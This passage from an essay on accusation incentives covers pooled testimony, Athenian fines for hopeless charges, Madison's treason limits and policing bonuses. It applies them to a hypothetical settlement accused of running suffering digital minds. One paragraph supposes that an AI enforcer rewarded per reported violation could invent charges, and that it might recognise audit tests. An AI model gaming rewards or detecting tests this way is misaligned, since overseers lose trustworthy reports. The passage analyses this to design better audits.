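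3. A witness who saw an offence therefore thinks that the other witness probably saw nothing. She expects to be the only accuser and to suffer for it.
4. A witness who saw nothing has more reason to think that the other one did see something. If he has a grudge, he expects company.
5. True accusers hold back and false ones come forward, until an accusation is hardly any evidence of guilt.

As the punishment grows, the chance that the manager commits an offence approaches the judge's standard of proof. If the judge needs to be 90% sure, about 90% of managers will offend. This happens because the accusations are such weak evidence that she can be 90% sure after hearing them only if she was nearly that sure beforehand.

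The result depends on pooling charges from several witnesses. With only one witness, Pei and Strulovici find that severe punishment makes accusations very reliable and offences rare, because the risk of retaliation deters false accusations more than true ones. The same happens with two witnesses if the judge requires proof of a specific offence. When pooling is unavoidable, a milder punishment can help. One accusation may then be enough to convict, so the manager tends to commit both offences or neither, and a witness who saw one can expect the other witness to support the accusation. Fewer managers offend, but those who do commit more offences.

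Pei and Strulovici (2021), in a version that replaces the earlier paper, qualify the advice against pooling. They look for the rule that leads to the fewest offences while keeping wrongful convictions below a set share. Requiring both witnesses to accuse can be the best rule if many people are inclined to accuse falsely. But this rule is hard to call fair, because an innocent person is then almost as likely to be convicted as a guilty one.

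*Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that guilty people tend to repeat their offences. A true victim then expects that other victims exist and may support her, while a false accuser has less reason to expect support. True victims therefore come forward sooner, which makes prompt accusations credible. This result depends heavily on whether violators restrain themselves. A council that calculates the risks might run a suffering program in only one of its ten data centres, whereas one that sees nothing wrong with it would probably run it in all of them.

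The model applies best to accusations by the settlement's own employees, who may have no documents and can lose their jobs and homes. It fits the AI enforcer poorly, because the enforcer needn't fear retaliation and can collect physical evidence. A harsher remedy doesn't make power readings and chip logs less accurate, although it may give the people who control these records more reason to falsify them.

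Whether charges are pooled or specific can change the verdict. Suppose an adjudicator thinks there is an 80% chance that the settlement ran a suffering program in one data centre and an independent 80% chance that it ran one in another. The chance of at least one violation is then 96%. Under a 90% standard of proof, the adjudicator would find against the settlement on a pooled charge of at least one violation, but would clear it on each specific charge.

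Clearing a group that is 96% likely to be guilty will strike many people as wrong, and Pei and Strulovici admit that judges may find it hard to keep to such a rule. An exit agreement could soften the rule by allowing inspections on pooled suspicion but requiring proof of a specific violation before forced reabsorption. An accuser would then have to name a program, a place and a time, so an innocent settlement would have something specific to disprove.

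### Fines for hopeless charges

Ancient Athens had no public prosecutor for most crimes, so any citizen could bring a public charge. Some people used this to blackmail others. To discourage them, the Athenians usually fined a prosecutor 1,000 drachmas, more than a year's wages for a labourer, if he won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes. He also lost the right to bring such cases again. In 330 BC, the orator Aeschines challenged a proposal to honour his rival Demosthenes, won less than a fifth of the votes, and left the city.

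Penalties for failed charges can also deter true ones, because a former engineer who saw the program running may tell the truth and still lose. The Athenian rule partly avoids this by punishing only charges that fail badly. Suppose true charges succeed 80% of the time and fail badly 2% of the time, while invented ones succeed 20% of the time and fail badly 60% of the time. The penalty is 50, a true accuser receives a reward of 10, and an inventor hopes to gain 100.

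| When the penalty of 50 applies | Expected result of a true charge | Expected result of an invented charge |
|---|---|---|
| After every failed charge | 8 − 5 − 10 = −7 | 20 − 5 − 40 = −25 |
| Only after a charge that fails badly | 8 − 5 − 1 = +2 | 20 − 5 − 30 = −15 |

Both rules deter people from inventing violations, but only the second lets the engineer come forward. The second rule works as long as true accusations rarely look hopeless. In a case about suffering, however, a true accusation could look hopeless because the adjudicator has the wrong theory of consciousness. It would be safer to excuse an accuser who discloses all her evidence and is honestly mistaken.

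The Athenians also made exceptions. Someone who prosecuted the ill-treatment of parents or orphans risked no penalty, however few votes he won, presumably because such victims had trouble defending themselves. Minds in a data centre have similar trouble. Prosecutors in certain cases of treason and other grave offences were also exempt for a long time, but the Athenians later extended the fine to them, apparently because people had abused the exemption.

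Fines could deter an individual accuser, but a fine of 10 units is too small to deter the order. After a hopeless charge, the order could instead lose the right to impose interim measures on that settlement for a year, except with a judge's permission. It should also compensate the settlement for its actual losses. Paying more than that could tempt a settlement to plant suspicious signs to provoke a charge and collect the money.

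Penalties don't solve the problem of pooled testimony either. Pei and Strulovici's main result still holds when accusers are fined if evidence later clears a convicted person. An earlier version of their paper, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019), proposes rewarding a lone accuser. This offsets her fear of retaliation and can make testimony reliable again, but it costs public money and gives an accuser and the accused a reason to collude and share the reward.

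### Madison on treason

The framers of the US Constitution expected politicians to accuse their rivals of treason, so they restricted the charge. Treason consists only of levying war against the United States or giving its enemies aid and comfort. A conviction requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act. Congress decides the punishment, but it can't take the traitor's property beyond his lifetime or stop his heirs from inheriting. In England, a traitor's land had gone to the Crown.

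James Madison defended these limits in *Federalist* No. 43 (1788), writing that rival factions had used "new-fangled and artificial treasons" to attack each other in turn. In the model, a fixed definition and a strict rule of proof lower p for an invented charge, and the limits on punishment lower V. Requiring both witnesses to have seen the same act also prevents a prosecutor from pooling weak evidence about several acts.

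The two-witness rule may let guilty people go free. In 1807 Aaron Burr, a former vice president, stood trial for treason over an alleged plot to set up his own country in the west. The prosecution couldn't produce two witnesses to his part in an act of war, and the jury acquitted him. Historians still disagree about what he was planning. A suffering program might have no human witnesses, so an exit agreement could instead require two independent kinds of evidence about the same program.

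Prosecutors can also avoid such limits by choosing a different charge. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, accused of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, were tried for conspiracy to commit espionage, which has no two-witness rule. They were executed in 1953. If an exit agreement required special proof only for "creating minds that suffer", the order could accuse the settlement of "endangering digital welfare" and ask for the same remedy. The agreement should therefore require special proof for any forced reabsorption, whatever the order calls the violation.

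Madison had in mind factions that might each hold power and later need protection. The settlement will never govern the order, so the order has less reason to restrain itself. The settlement's founders would have to obtain these limits before leaving.

### An enforcer with nothing to gain

An enforcer that gains nothing from finding violations may do very little to look for them, and one that fears punishment for mistakes may do even less. Polinsky and Che discuss earlier work on private enforcers who collect the fines for violations they uncover. Depending on the circumstances, these enforcers may enforce the law too much or too little, so the best reward may be smaller or larger than the fine.

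Adamson and Rentschler's *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* models this balance mathematically. A police officer divides a fixed budget between patrolling, which interrupts thefts, and investigating, which helps identify the thief. She earns a bonus for each case that ends in a punishment and risks a reprimand for each false conviction. If the reprimand is too heavy, she patrols less and there is more theft. If it is too light, she investigates carelessly and more innocent people are convicted. Careless investigation also encourages theft, because thieves are less likely to be the ones punished. Theft is lowest when the bonus and the reprimand are balanced.

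The clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police count as solved, can mislead anyone who tries to find this balance, because in the model it can rise while theft and false convictions both increase. Adamson and Rentschler mention a case in Biscayne Park, a village near Miami, where an officer told internal investigators that colleagues had been instructed to arrest black people with criminal records and pin unsolved burglaries on them. The aim was a clearance rate of 100%. The village's former police chief later went to prison for his part in the false arrests. These police invented charges to improve a statistic, without seizing any property.

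An AI enforcer could acquire a similar motive if its developers rewarded it during training for each violation it reported, or if the order replaced versions that reported too few. Rewarding accuracy on cases with known answers would be better. Auditors could secretly run harmless programs that imitate the known signs of a violation, along with ordinary programs that look odd, and measure both missed violations and false charges. This would give the enforcer a reason to search without rewarding it for every violation it reports. However, such tests can't show whether the known signs have anything to do with suffering, and a capable enforcer might recognise some of them as tests.

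### Gains that aren't money

Some accusers don't want the data centres. They may hate the settlement's religion, or believe that nobody should have been allowed to leave. The officers who staged the explosion at Mukden wanted a larger Japanese empire, and a rule against personal profit wouldn't have stopped them.

Suppose an activist values the end of the settlement at 80 units but has no financial interest in it. With the original penalty and chance of success, inventing a violation gives her an expected gain of 16 − 5 − 8 = 3. Decoupling the remedy by sending the confiscated equipment to a third community doesn't change her incentive. A targeted remedy does reduce it, because she may care very little about the removal of one machine.

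An activist may also sincerely believe her accusation because she already thinks the settlement is evil. The charge is still an invented violation if she has no adequate ground for it, but a penalty won't deter someone who is certain she will win. The adjudicator can only reject her charge, so in her case the quality of the evidence matters more than the incentives.

### How innocent groups respond

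The threat of forced reabsorption also changes the behaviour of groups that have done nothing wrong. Suppose some of a complying settlement's medical research looks suspicious, so it faces a 4% chance of a false finding if it lets inspectors see everything. If it hides the research, it loses 1 unit but reduces that chance to 1%.

| Loss from a false finding | Expected cost of openness | Expected cost of hiding |
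|---|---|---|
| 100 (forced reabsorption) | 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 5 (removal of equipment) | 0.2 | 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 |

The settlement has nothing to gain from secrecy under the mild remedy, but if threatened with reabsorption, it hides even lawful research. Anyone who discovers this will suspect something worse. The more often innocent groups hide research, the weaker secrecy becomes as evidence of guilt, for the same reason that refusing to cooperate doesn't prove a violation.

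Governments can have other reasons to look guilty. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the United States' reaction to his refusal to admit inspectors. A settlement with hostile neighbours might also want them to be unsure what it has in its data centres.

Fear may lead a settlement to arm itself too. This could deter an invented charge. If expected resistance lowers the value of reabsorption to the order from 100 units to 60, inventing a charge is no longer worthwhile. But the order can't easily tell whether the weapons are meant to protect an innocent settlement or a guilty one, and it may act before the settlement becomes stronger. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to defend itself make the other side feel less safe.

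The weapons might also break another exit condition, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction, so fear of a false finding could lead a compliant settlement to commit a real violation. Software that stops the enforcer from taking over without a tribunal's permission would give an innocent settlement much of the same protection without helping a guilty one resist a correct finding.
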